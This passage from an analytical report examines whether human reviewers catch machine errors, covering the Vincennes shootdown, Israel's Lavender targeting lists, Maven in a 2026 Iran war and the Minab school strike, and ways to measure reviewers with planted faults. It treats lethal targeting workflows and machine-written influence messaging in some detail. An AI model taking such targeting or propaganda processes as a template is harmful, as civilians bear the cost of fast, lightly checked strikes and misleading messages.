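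Not everyone agreed. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Operators on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, recalled concluding that the aircraft was an airliner. Their captain judged that it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

Rogers's air-warfare adviser asked to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Rogers refused because the ship had detected no radar signals to support the identification. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. He repeated this whenever there was a gap in network traffic, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser could have seen the true altitude on his own console but passed on the report without looking. "I had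 no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers decided to fire within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, and his two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

Investigators could not fully explain the false reports. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also thought the coordinator might have confused the aircraft's range with its altitude.

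Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner descended through that altitude only 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor. The tapes later showed otherwise. Without them, investigators would have had to rely much more on witnesses who sincerely but wrongly remembered the airliner descending before it was hit.

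### What Aegis displayed

In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew "rejected this output". Their source is the Georgetown study, which gives much the same account and cites a 2018 article in the naval magazine Proceedings, so the two papers count as one source for this claim.

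The official investigation does not support their summary. The table compares what the crew reported at the time or remembered afterwards with the data in Aegis.

| | Crew's reports and recollections | Data in Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode II, code 1100 | Mode III, code 6760, throughout |
| Altitude near launch | About 7,800 feet, descending | About 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed near launch | 445 knots | 385 knots |
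| Identity | F-14 | No identification by the machine; the crew entered "unknown-assumed enemy", then "F-14" |

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian for the crew. Crowe wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because military aircraft can also use that mode and Iranian military aircraft had done so.

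Operators could see the aircraft's altitude and code only by selecting its track on their individual consoles. The large screens in front of Captain Rogers showed its position, its course and the label "F-14", which a sailor had typed, but could not show its altitude in real time. Investigators could not recover what Rogers or his adviser had selected on their own consoles, but Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and normally relied on his operators to read the consoles for him.

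At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew had misinterpreted data on altitude, speed and bearing. This account fits the evidence better than the claim that they had rejected a correct identification. But it still makes some of them look better than they should, because the adviser did not read the data at all.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data in Aegis. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying towards him without answering warnings. All three were judging their own armed forces, and Crowe's view was the most favorable to the Navy. But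 he was right that correct data would not have shown Rogers who was on board.

The Vincennes is therefore a weak example of algorithm aversion. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the crew distrusted Aegis. They accepted one stray machine reading too readily, then relied on what they told each other. The accident does show that correct data doesn't help if the people deciding don't use it. A crew that ignored its consoles out of distrust could also shoot down an airliner, though that is an inference from this case.

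### How the Army and Navy ran similar machines

Patriot and Aegis have nearly the same capabilities. Each can help operators identify a track, recommend an attack or fire without a human order. In the Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army governed Patriot with how the Navy governed Aegis. The Army's doctrine and drills favoured relying on the system's output, and its operators in effect handed responsibility to the software. The Navy had several sailors help identify each track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Its training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction, and made the sailors on watch responsible for the result.

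The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, which weakens it as evidence of the Navy's training at the time. It also requires sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get a correct IFF reply. That moves the decision from the machine to a person following a rule. The Vincennes operator's entry, "unknown-assumed enemy", had the same effect, and from then on somebody had to prove that the airliner was harmless.

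Rogers had also changed how his crew worked in the Persian Gulf, putting his most experienced air-warfare officer beside him as an adviser. The coordinator's post, which that officer would normally have strengthened, went to someone who had not finished qualifying. Crist thought the change had removed a double check on the reports reaching the captain. Fogarty added that the adviser also had to talk on the radio, which left him less able to assess the aircraft himself. Almost everyone on the team was qualified and the ship had top readiness ratings, yet a false report reached the captain through two people, neither of whom checked it.

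These organisations made it easier to accept information than to question it, though the Vincennes crew accepted colleagues' reports more than the machine's output. The Patriot case is therefore better evidence that an organisation can produce automation bias. Operators learned to trust the software from the manual, the drills and the system's reputation, and requiring a person to order the launch did not reliably remove that habit. Replacement soldiers would have learned the same habit if the Army had changed nothing else.

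Two services and a handful of accidents are too few to show how much difference the defaults made. Patriot crews also had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave less time to react than most aircraft do. The Georgetown study does not count the attacks that either service's approach stopped or the friendly aircraft it avoided shooting down.

Responsibility was also hard to settle afterwards. Fogarty found no culpable conduct aboard the ship, but Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information. Crowe opposed the letter, and the secretary of defense withdrew it. Although the Navy's system put responsibility on people, no one on board was formally penalized.

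### Seconds and hours

An officer reviewing a surrender leaflet usually has hours and risks little by waiting, so the accidents cannot show how often he would miss an error. If he failed to look at the document on his desk, he would have much less excuse than the Vincennes adviser had.

The difference in decision time also changes which default makes sense. An air-defence unit can justify a rule to fire when in doubt, because the missile may be real. A headquarters takes the same kind of risk if it releases leaflets when in doubt, but it doesn't have the same need to act.

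A label can mislead someone reviewing a leaflet even if he has plenty of time. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes's screens looked like the computer's own identification, although a sailor had typed it in after hearing another sailor's report. Similarly, if an analyst marks a leaflet's claim about hunger "confirmed" in a shared file, later reviewers will see that word before they see the evidence. They will look for the original interview only if they wonder who added the label and why.

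## Human approval of AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza and Iran, the Israeli and US militaries have used software to recommend targets much faster than their staffs could find them by hand. Both say that people decide what to strike. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had about a minute, the people approving these targets could in principle take hours. Accounts differ on how much of that time they spent checking the recommendations and on whether their commanders wanted them to check.

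### From a score to a strike

Most of the attention has gone to two programs used by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender suggests people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

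According to these officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known members and looked for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests features that such a machine could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

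Officers set a threshold score, and everyone above it became a potential target. The list of potential targets held 37,000 people at its peak. For a low-ranking suspect, an officer checked only that the person was male. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" then alerted staff when the man entered his family home. The staff chose a bomb, usually an unguided one, and compared the expected civilian deaths with a fixed allowance, which the officers put at 15 or 20 in the early weeks. The air force then bombed the house. Sometimes the man had already left, and nobody had checked again before the strike.

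An analyst examined each target the Gospel suggested, and a senior officer added those that passed to a "target bank" of approved locations. In 2023 a former chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day.

### What a 20-second check could catch

One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man, for instance by listening to the target's voice, and did dozens of these checks a day. An examination of the likely civilian deaths came afterwards, so the 20 seconds did not cover the whole decision to bomb. But nothing after his check tested whether the man was a militant, and B. considered himself no more than "a stamp of approval".

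The check could catch only one kind of error, a woman marked as a militant. The army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The check would have passed all of these. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are not militants, and 20 of those 100 are women. A reviewer who never misjudges a voice would stop 20 errors and pass the other 80, even if he had ten minutes to check each person's sex.

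The officers said this protocol followed a test about two weeks into the war, when staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. The sample was large enough that chance would shift the result by only about three percentage points either way. But the result applied only to the threshold and the definition of a militant in use at the time. B. recalled that officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and that broader definitions sometimes brought in police officers and civil defence workers. If the scores tracked ties to Hamas, names with lower scores were wrong more often, so the army could not keep assuming 90% accuracy without repeating the test.

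The system may have misidentified thousands of civilians, according to a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people marked is 3,700, but Lavender marked many more people than the air force struck, and nobody has published how many strikes were based on its lists. One officer remembered the mass bombing of junior militants lasting only a week or two, whereas others said officers adopted the lists freely from about the third week. If the first officer was right, officers may have used the quick check for fewer strikes than the size of the list suggests.

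### The Israeli military's denial

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In June, the IDF (2024) gave a fuller account of the procedure, saying that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after a separate estimate of civilian harm. It said the analyst may not rely on either program alone.

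On this account, the software points the reviewer to a file, and he builds the case from the evidence himself. According to the unnamed officers, the reviewer confirms one detail and passes the file on.

The IDF's account and the magazine's are partly compatible, because the IDF was mostly describing its rules, and officers may have skipped a step that the directives required. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does. Three people later told The Washington Post that it scored people by how likely they were to be militants, and in a 2023 lecture an officer of Unit 8200 described a tool that ranked people and a threshold for attacking them. This evidence favours the magazine's account. There is much less evidence about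 how often officers skipped the required checks, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

### Three minutes or five hours

The Washington Post published an investigation in December 2024, based on accounts from more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It found that checking a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person confirmed that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

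In this account, how thoroughly analysts reviewed targets varied by week and unit. An analyst with five hours could look for evidence beyond what Lavender had supplied, while one with three minutes could perhaps read a summary of Lavender's evidence. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. If all of them had done nothing but review targets for twelve hours a day, five-hour checks on 37,000 names would have taken about seven weeks, and three-minute checks about six hours. These figures come from different sources and the list kept changing, so the calculation is only a guide to how much time commanders could save by shortening reviews.

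According to the newspaper, reports to senior commanders also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and a former official doubted that the people writing them always knew. A commander who wanted to be stricter with machine-derived claims therefore could not identify them. Some of those claims needed stricter review, because an internal audit had found that Arabic-language software misunderstood slang. One system could not tell whether a conversation was about watermelons or bombs, because Hamas operatives used the same word for both.

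Software also estimated how many civilians a strike would endanger. For a campaign against about 50 buildings, one unit divided the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the display turned green and the target could go to a commander. Suppose that 400 of a district's 1,000 residents have stayed, including 160 children without phones. If the other 240 each have one phone connected to the tower, the formula gives 24% and the display turns green, although 40% of the residents are still there. To find the error, the commander would have to ask how the unit calculated the percentage, because looking at the display for longer would not reveal it.

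### A biased reviewer or an accepted error level

In a footnote to their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports that reviewers had only seconds to check targets in Gaza were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted. Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had made a similar argument in The National (2024). He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had "the wrong rules" and not because the machines were malfunctioning.

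The footnote cites the Washington Post's investigation, which supports only part of it. The newspaper found checks that lasted hours, but also periods when the only check was that the target was a man, as B. had described. Officers quoted by +972 Magazine give stronger support to the second half of the footnote. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Another argued that in war an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders, and that the army had to accept errors about the rest.

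A reviewer may quickly approve a wrong target because of automation bias, meaning he trusts the software too much, or because his commander knows roughly how often the software is wrong and orders staff to act on its recommendations anyway. B. knew about the 10% error rate, knew that his check would miss most of the errors, and did what the protocol required. Nearly 60 states have endorsed a declaration that calls for training against automation bias, but such training would have taught B. little, because his beliefs about the machine were already roughly accurate.

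His commanders may have been the ones who trusted Lavender too much. If they still assumed 90% accuracy after lowering the threshold, they were relying on a figure that no longer described the list. It is also hard to say that a senior commander accepted the machine's error rate for a particular target if he could not tell from his report that a machine was involved. The footnote's explanation therefore fits the officers who wrote the protocol better than those who approved individual strikes.

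The accepted error rate also mattered less than the accepted number of civilian deaths. Suppose that 100 strikes target alleged junior militants, ten of whom are misidentified, and that each strike kills its target and 15 bystanders, the most that was reportedly allowed. Perfect identity checks would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 160 people, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 1,350 bystanders. The IDF denies setting such limits by category, and actual deaths per strike varied. Under either account, however, a reviewer who checked identities had no influence over how many civilian deaths were accepted.

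The commander of an influence campaign can also set the level of error he accepts, perhaps without noticing. If he knows that one machine-written leaflet in ten contains a false claim and tells his staff to check only the language, they will catch almost no false claims, however alert they are. An investigator who tested the staff for automation bias might find none.

### Maven Smart System

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir built it as part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system works. It gathers drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets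 and mark them with yellow boxes. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The target then appears on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user selects one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

A large language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language. It can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. According to press reports, the model used during the Iran campaign was Anthropic's Claude. Each suggestion gives the reviewer something to check beyond whether an object in an image, such as a truck, was identified correctly.

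After a target appears on the map, other staff work on it before the strike. In the Central Command process that Defense One (2026) describes, a weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff write orders for the units. Maven can shorten several of these steps, but getting a target to the lawyer sooner does not help the lawyer read any faster.

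Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, gave the official position in a video on 11 March. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes him as promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. By then, US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

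There were more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. That rate is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a target, because staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand and several people can review different targets at once. Cooper's statement doesn't settle the question either, because a commander who quickly approves a list of 200 targets has still made a final human decision about each of them. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well Maven had performed.

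### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven concerns staffing and comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US history, could draw on more than 2,000 staff.

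The comparison is accurate within its limits, but later writers have overstated it. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, whereas Probasco describes equal performance with a hundredth of the staff. A 2026 CSET follow-up repeats the figures, citing the earlier study rather than a new measurement. The corps achieved its result in exercises against practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, and she does not define performance or give an error rate.

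Army leaders told her they wanted firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which built Maven's image-recognition models, later said the system could already make 1,000 recommendations an hour.

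Those recommendations need more checking in some places than in others. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, according to Newswav. A reviewer who had learned to trust the yellow boxes over a city would have to trust them less there. Soldiers can make that adjustment, and Probasco describes troops who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather shifted and had the developers improve it. But those troops worked beside the developers and had regular exercises for finding mistakes, which a headquarters in the first week of a war does not have.

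### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards base, and the agency still labelled it a military target.

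Central Command received the findings of an independent military investigation in April, but an official told Egypt Independent that it needed more time because the failures went back years. By late September the Pentagon had published nothing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), anonymous officials involved in the inquiry blamed an accumulation of small failures. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to protect civilians. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that none of those staff reviewed the site, and that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

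Some Central Command personnel also expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If they skipped a check because no warning appeared, they made an error of omission. These news reports all seem to rely on one Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement does not corroborate its findings.

By 2018, commercial satellite images showed a football field and brightly painted buildings at the site, evidence that could have saved the school. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that a US analyst noted changes there in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. A reviewer who opened the target's record would have seen it listed as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and so would a second reviewer. Both needed a recent picture of the building. An outdated roster would mislead reviewers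 of the surrender leaflet in the same way.

An earlier report, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), points to a different failure. It says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the officials accepted a risk they had been warned about, which is closer to the Gaza protocol than to automation bias. Both reports could be true if the warnings appeared in one program while staff relied on another, or if the people who dismissed the warnings did not tell the staff below them. The unpublished inquiry presumably records what happened.

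Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* plays down the software's role. Former military leaders told the outlet that the compound was probably on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the last day or two before the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data. They may well be right that no machine chose the school, but the software could still have led people to stop looking for mistakes, as the officials describe.

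A United Nations fact-finding mission judged the failure more severely, finding that the US had directed the strike while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*. The mission assessed the state's conduct and did not say which officer should have rechecked the target.

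Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with it. The tool should help, and it might find something like the 2019 note if it can search the right database. But staff also have more reason to expect a warning now, so they may be less likely than before to recheck a stale record that the tool misses.

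### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers fully and partially autonomous weapons. In their 2026 policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because people assume it leaves human judgement intact, when in fact it narrows the choices before the commander sees them.

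The directive applies when a missile's own computer selects a building, but not when a program in a headquarters puts the same building at the top of a list and an officer approves it after a glance. The law of war covers both strikes, and Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. That policy does not specify what a person must look at before selecting one.

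Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive. They want the chain of command to name one person as accountable for each engagement that involves such software, and operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. They also want logs detailed enough to reconstruct each recommendation, and legal reviews of the software itself. Careful review at every stage would use up much of the time that Maven saves, so commanders are likely to resist it. Such review might not have protected the school either, because if the site came from an old list, nobody had to treat it as an AI-generated target. A rule against strikes based on imagery older than a set number of months would have addressed the fault more directly.

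The update that the president ordered in June was due by 3 September and may already be in force. It would close the gap only if it covered programs whose output goes to a person instead of a weapon.

### What commanders do with the time saved

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, gave the best argument that such software can make targeting more careful. In an interview quoted by CSIS, he said that before Maven, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes at that ratio and software cut collection from 97 minutes to seven, staff could spend the other 93 minutes on analysis, or they could keep analysis at three minutes and process ten targets in the same 100 minutes.

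Commanders in both wars seem to have used much of the speed gained from AI to pursue more targets. B. remembered superiors shouting at his unit to bring them more, and the White House wanted an overwhelming first day in Iran. RUSI concluded that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, though it accepted that the technology could refine targeting. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who wants Western armies to adopt these tools, told The Washington Post that they were a game-changer for pace but he did not think they were one for quality.

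Speed can also protect people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. The crew can act on that warning at once, and a false alarm usually leads only to a detour, which is much less serious than a false target.

Human judgement is not always safer than a machine's. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. The IDF claims that its tools have reduced harm to civilians and made its process more accurate. That may be true of some of them, but an internal audit found that one of its language programs was less accurate than a human officer would have been.

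Neither side in this argument can point to published error rates for targeting with and without the software. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no error rate. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, warns that people may rely too much on the system, and she gives none either. An army could measure the error rate fairly easily in exercises, where the organisers know which targets are real and can plant false ones. The 18th Airborne Corps has run such exercises for years, but its published results give only the size of the targeting cell, not the number of wrong targets it stopped.

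## What the cases share, and what makes review catch errors

Reviewers have failed to catch mistakes both when they had ten seconds to decide and when they had most of a year. The table compares the main cases by review time and the other conditions that affect whether a person can catch them.

| Case | Time per decision | Volume | Independent evidence | Feedback on mistakes | Power to refuse | Error seen |
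|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccine campaign | No pressing deadline | At least 300 accounts | Public, but unclear whether anyone asked for it | Warnings from Facebook, which had little effect | Diplomats had lost their veto | Officials overruled a sound objection |
| SOCOM's planned AI agents | Probably seconds or minutes | Very high | Hard to get in time | None yet | Undecided | None yet |
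| Chatbot puzzles | 30 seconds or no limit | About seven puzzles | The person's own reasoning | In some groups only | Complete | People followed wrong answers |
| CopyCop | As long as the operators liked | Over 19,000 articles by March 2024 | The copied news stories | Public exposure, which they ignored | Complete | Chatbot remarks left in articles |
| Aircraft identification | 7 or 10 seconds | Ten rounds | A guide, usable in the easier rounds | In practice rounds only | Complete | People switched to wrong answers |
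| Patriot | About a minute | Not published | Unclear | After the deaths | Formal, but drills discouraged it | Crews accepted wrong labels |
| USS Vincennes | Seven minutes in all | One airliner, during a gun battle | On the crew's consoles | After the deaths | The captain's | Officers believed false reports from colleagues |
| Gaza | 20 seconds to five hours | Up to 37,000 names | Sometimes not required | Not published | In the quick check, only if the target was a woman | Officers passed men wrongly marked as militants |
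| Iran | Not published | Over 13,000 targets in 38 days | Satellite images and a note in another database | After the strike | The commander's | US forces struck a school listed as a base |

In most of these failures, somebody had evidence of the mistake or could easily have got it. The Vincennes's consoles showed the airliner's true altitude, but the officer who could have corrected the captain did not look at his console. Six diplomats had described the danger of the vaccine posts but could not stop them. A commander who wants better review should find out who is likely to know that a draft is wrong, and whether that person can stop it.

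The table cannot show how often review fails, because successful reviews seldom become public. High volume and short decision times also tend to occur together, so a handful of cases cannot show which does more harm.

### Messages and targets

A message reviewer usually has time to wait when in doubt, which an air-defence crew often lacks, but he gets less feedback. Investigators can usually establish what a missile hit, even if they take months and their superiors don't publish the answer. A message unit may never learn that a leaflet contained a falsehood, or that the falsehood kept conscripts from surrendering. The unit therefore cannot tell from results what share of errors its reviewers catch, and has to test them on messages with known errors.

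### Two hundred drafts a day

Suppose the team's software now writes replies to online posts as well as leaflets. It produces 200 drafts a day, ten of which contain a serious fault (these numbers are invented). A reviewer needs ten hours to read all the drafts at three minutes each, or about 67 minutes at 20 seconds each.

With three minutes per draft, he catches 80% of the faults, so he stops eight faulty drafts and releases two. The team then gets a better model that produces serious faults in only 1% of drafts, or two a day. After a week of finding almost nothing wrong, he begins to skim, and his catch rate falls to 30%. The commander, pleased with the new model, doubles the output.

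| | Drafts a day | Faulty | Catch rate | Faulty drafts released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, careful reviewer | 200 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| New model, careful reviewer | 200 | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| New model, relaxed reviewer | 200 | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| New model, relaxed reviewer, double output | 400 | 4 | 30% | 2.8 |

The audience now receives more faulty messages than before, although the model is five times as accurate. Faults have fallen from about 1% to 0.7% of output, and that share may be the better measure for trivial mistakes. For false promises of safe passage, the total number matters more, because each one can get somebody killed.

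The commander may not notice any of this. If he sent out the new model's 200 drafts a day unread, he would release two faulty ones a day, the same number that got past the careful reviewer before. Review may then look like a waste of time, even though a careful reviewer would still cut the number from two to 0.4.

Overloaded reviewers may also change the procedure themselves. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, write that they expect officers who cannot keep up to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission. The leaflet team's reviewer might approve forty replies with one click, or mark a whole category as routine so that it skips review. His headquarters would still say that it had a human in the loop, although he would at most be supervising the machine.

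Hill and Gerras offer an argument rather than data. They doubt that human approval can work at all in high-intensity combat, where nobody can slow the pace. A message team could reduce its workload by asking the software for its best 60 drafts instead of 200. One person could read those in three hours, at three minutes each.

### When the machine is nearly always right

The fall from 80% to 30% is made up, but there is some reason to expect a fall, because Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines. Kahn and colleagues infer from this that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes a little further than the finding, which compares machines whose accuracy is constant with machines whose accuracy varies. People may relax because a machine is predictable, in which case a consistently mediocre one could have some of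 the same effect.

Reviewers' first impressions of a system also affect how well they catch its errors. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments, with 19,774 participants in total, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. In one of these, by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated the system. An officer whose first fifty machine-written leaflets are excellent may therefore be more likely to miss errors in later ones.

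A reviewer may also carry his trust over from old software to new. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Duan and colleagues, which found that people transfer trust from one AI system to another but rarely from one human teammate to another. Under the Pentagon's order to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of release, a reviewer could trust a model before he has used it enough to see it make a mistake.

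None of this is a reason to prefer a worse machine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) found that people missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but made far fewer errors when it correctly flagged a prescribing error. The aim is to keep that benefit while ensuring that somebody still checks the machine's output.

### Measuring review with planted faults

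The approval record will not show that a reviewer has begun to skim. Someone outside the reviewer's office can check for this by mixing drafts written with known faults into the reviewer's ordinary work. The software must block those drafts from release even if the reviewer approves them.

Suppose a reviewer stops 35 of 50 planted faults over a month. His measured catch rate is 70%, but with so few faults, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 56% to 81%. The test can therefore distinguish a reviewer who catches 70% from one who catches 30%, but not from one who catches 80%. If he stopped 140 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

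A reviewer's overall catch rate can also hide a type of error he is unable to check. He might catch all 20 wrong place names, 15 of 20 unsupported claims and none of the ten mistranslations, for an overall rate of 70%. Telling him to concentrate would not help him catch the mistranslations, so his unit needs to find him a linguist.

The organisers should also count how many sound drafts the reviewer stops, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. If the software also screens drafts for problems, some of the planted faults should be ones it does not flag. Romeo and Conti report that users in a study by Matzen and colleagues found it harder to notice a target the AI had missed than to recognise a false alarm. A test that used only false alarms would probably overstate the reviewer's ability to catch errors.

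Organisers can use planted faults to test value judgements only if the commander has already settled the question. If he has forbidden threats to conscripts' families, for example, they can plant a leaflet that makes such a threat and see whether reviewers catch it.

### Warnings, training and accountability

Measuring the catch rate does not show how to raise it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed mostly medical research and listed training and an emphasis on accountability among the things that can reduce automation bias. Later experiments give mixed support to both.

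Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a warning and an appeal to responsibility in a simulated hiring task. They told 33 people that the AI system could make errors and made 32 others responsible for the decision, while a control group of 28 received neither message. The table gives averages for the first task, in which participants could open detail pages to check the basis for the system's advice.

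| | Control | Told about errors | Made responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on one level's main pages | 234 seconds | 121 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Time on that level's detail pages | 48 seconds | 74 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Clicks on the detail pages | 12.5 | 22.1 | 14.5 |

People who knew about the errors clicked on the details far more often but spent only about half as long on the main pages. A supervisor who timed them overall would have thought them less careful. Their extra time on the details could be due to chance, because people within each group varied a great deal, but the extra clicks are less likely to be. According to Romeo and Conti, the warning increased checking, and people who checked more made more accurate decisions. Emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on checking.

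Other tests of accountability have had mixed results. The pilots in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues did no better when the researchers made them formally accountable. But Kupfer and colleagues also discuss flight-simulator research by Skitka and her colleagues, in which students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. The effect may therefore depend on what people are accountable for. An officer who must explain to his general why only twelve replies went out today is accountable for the number sent, and will probably approve more of them.

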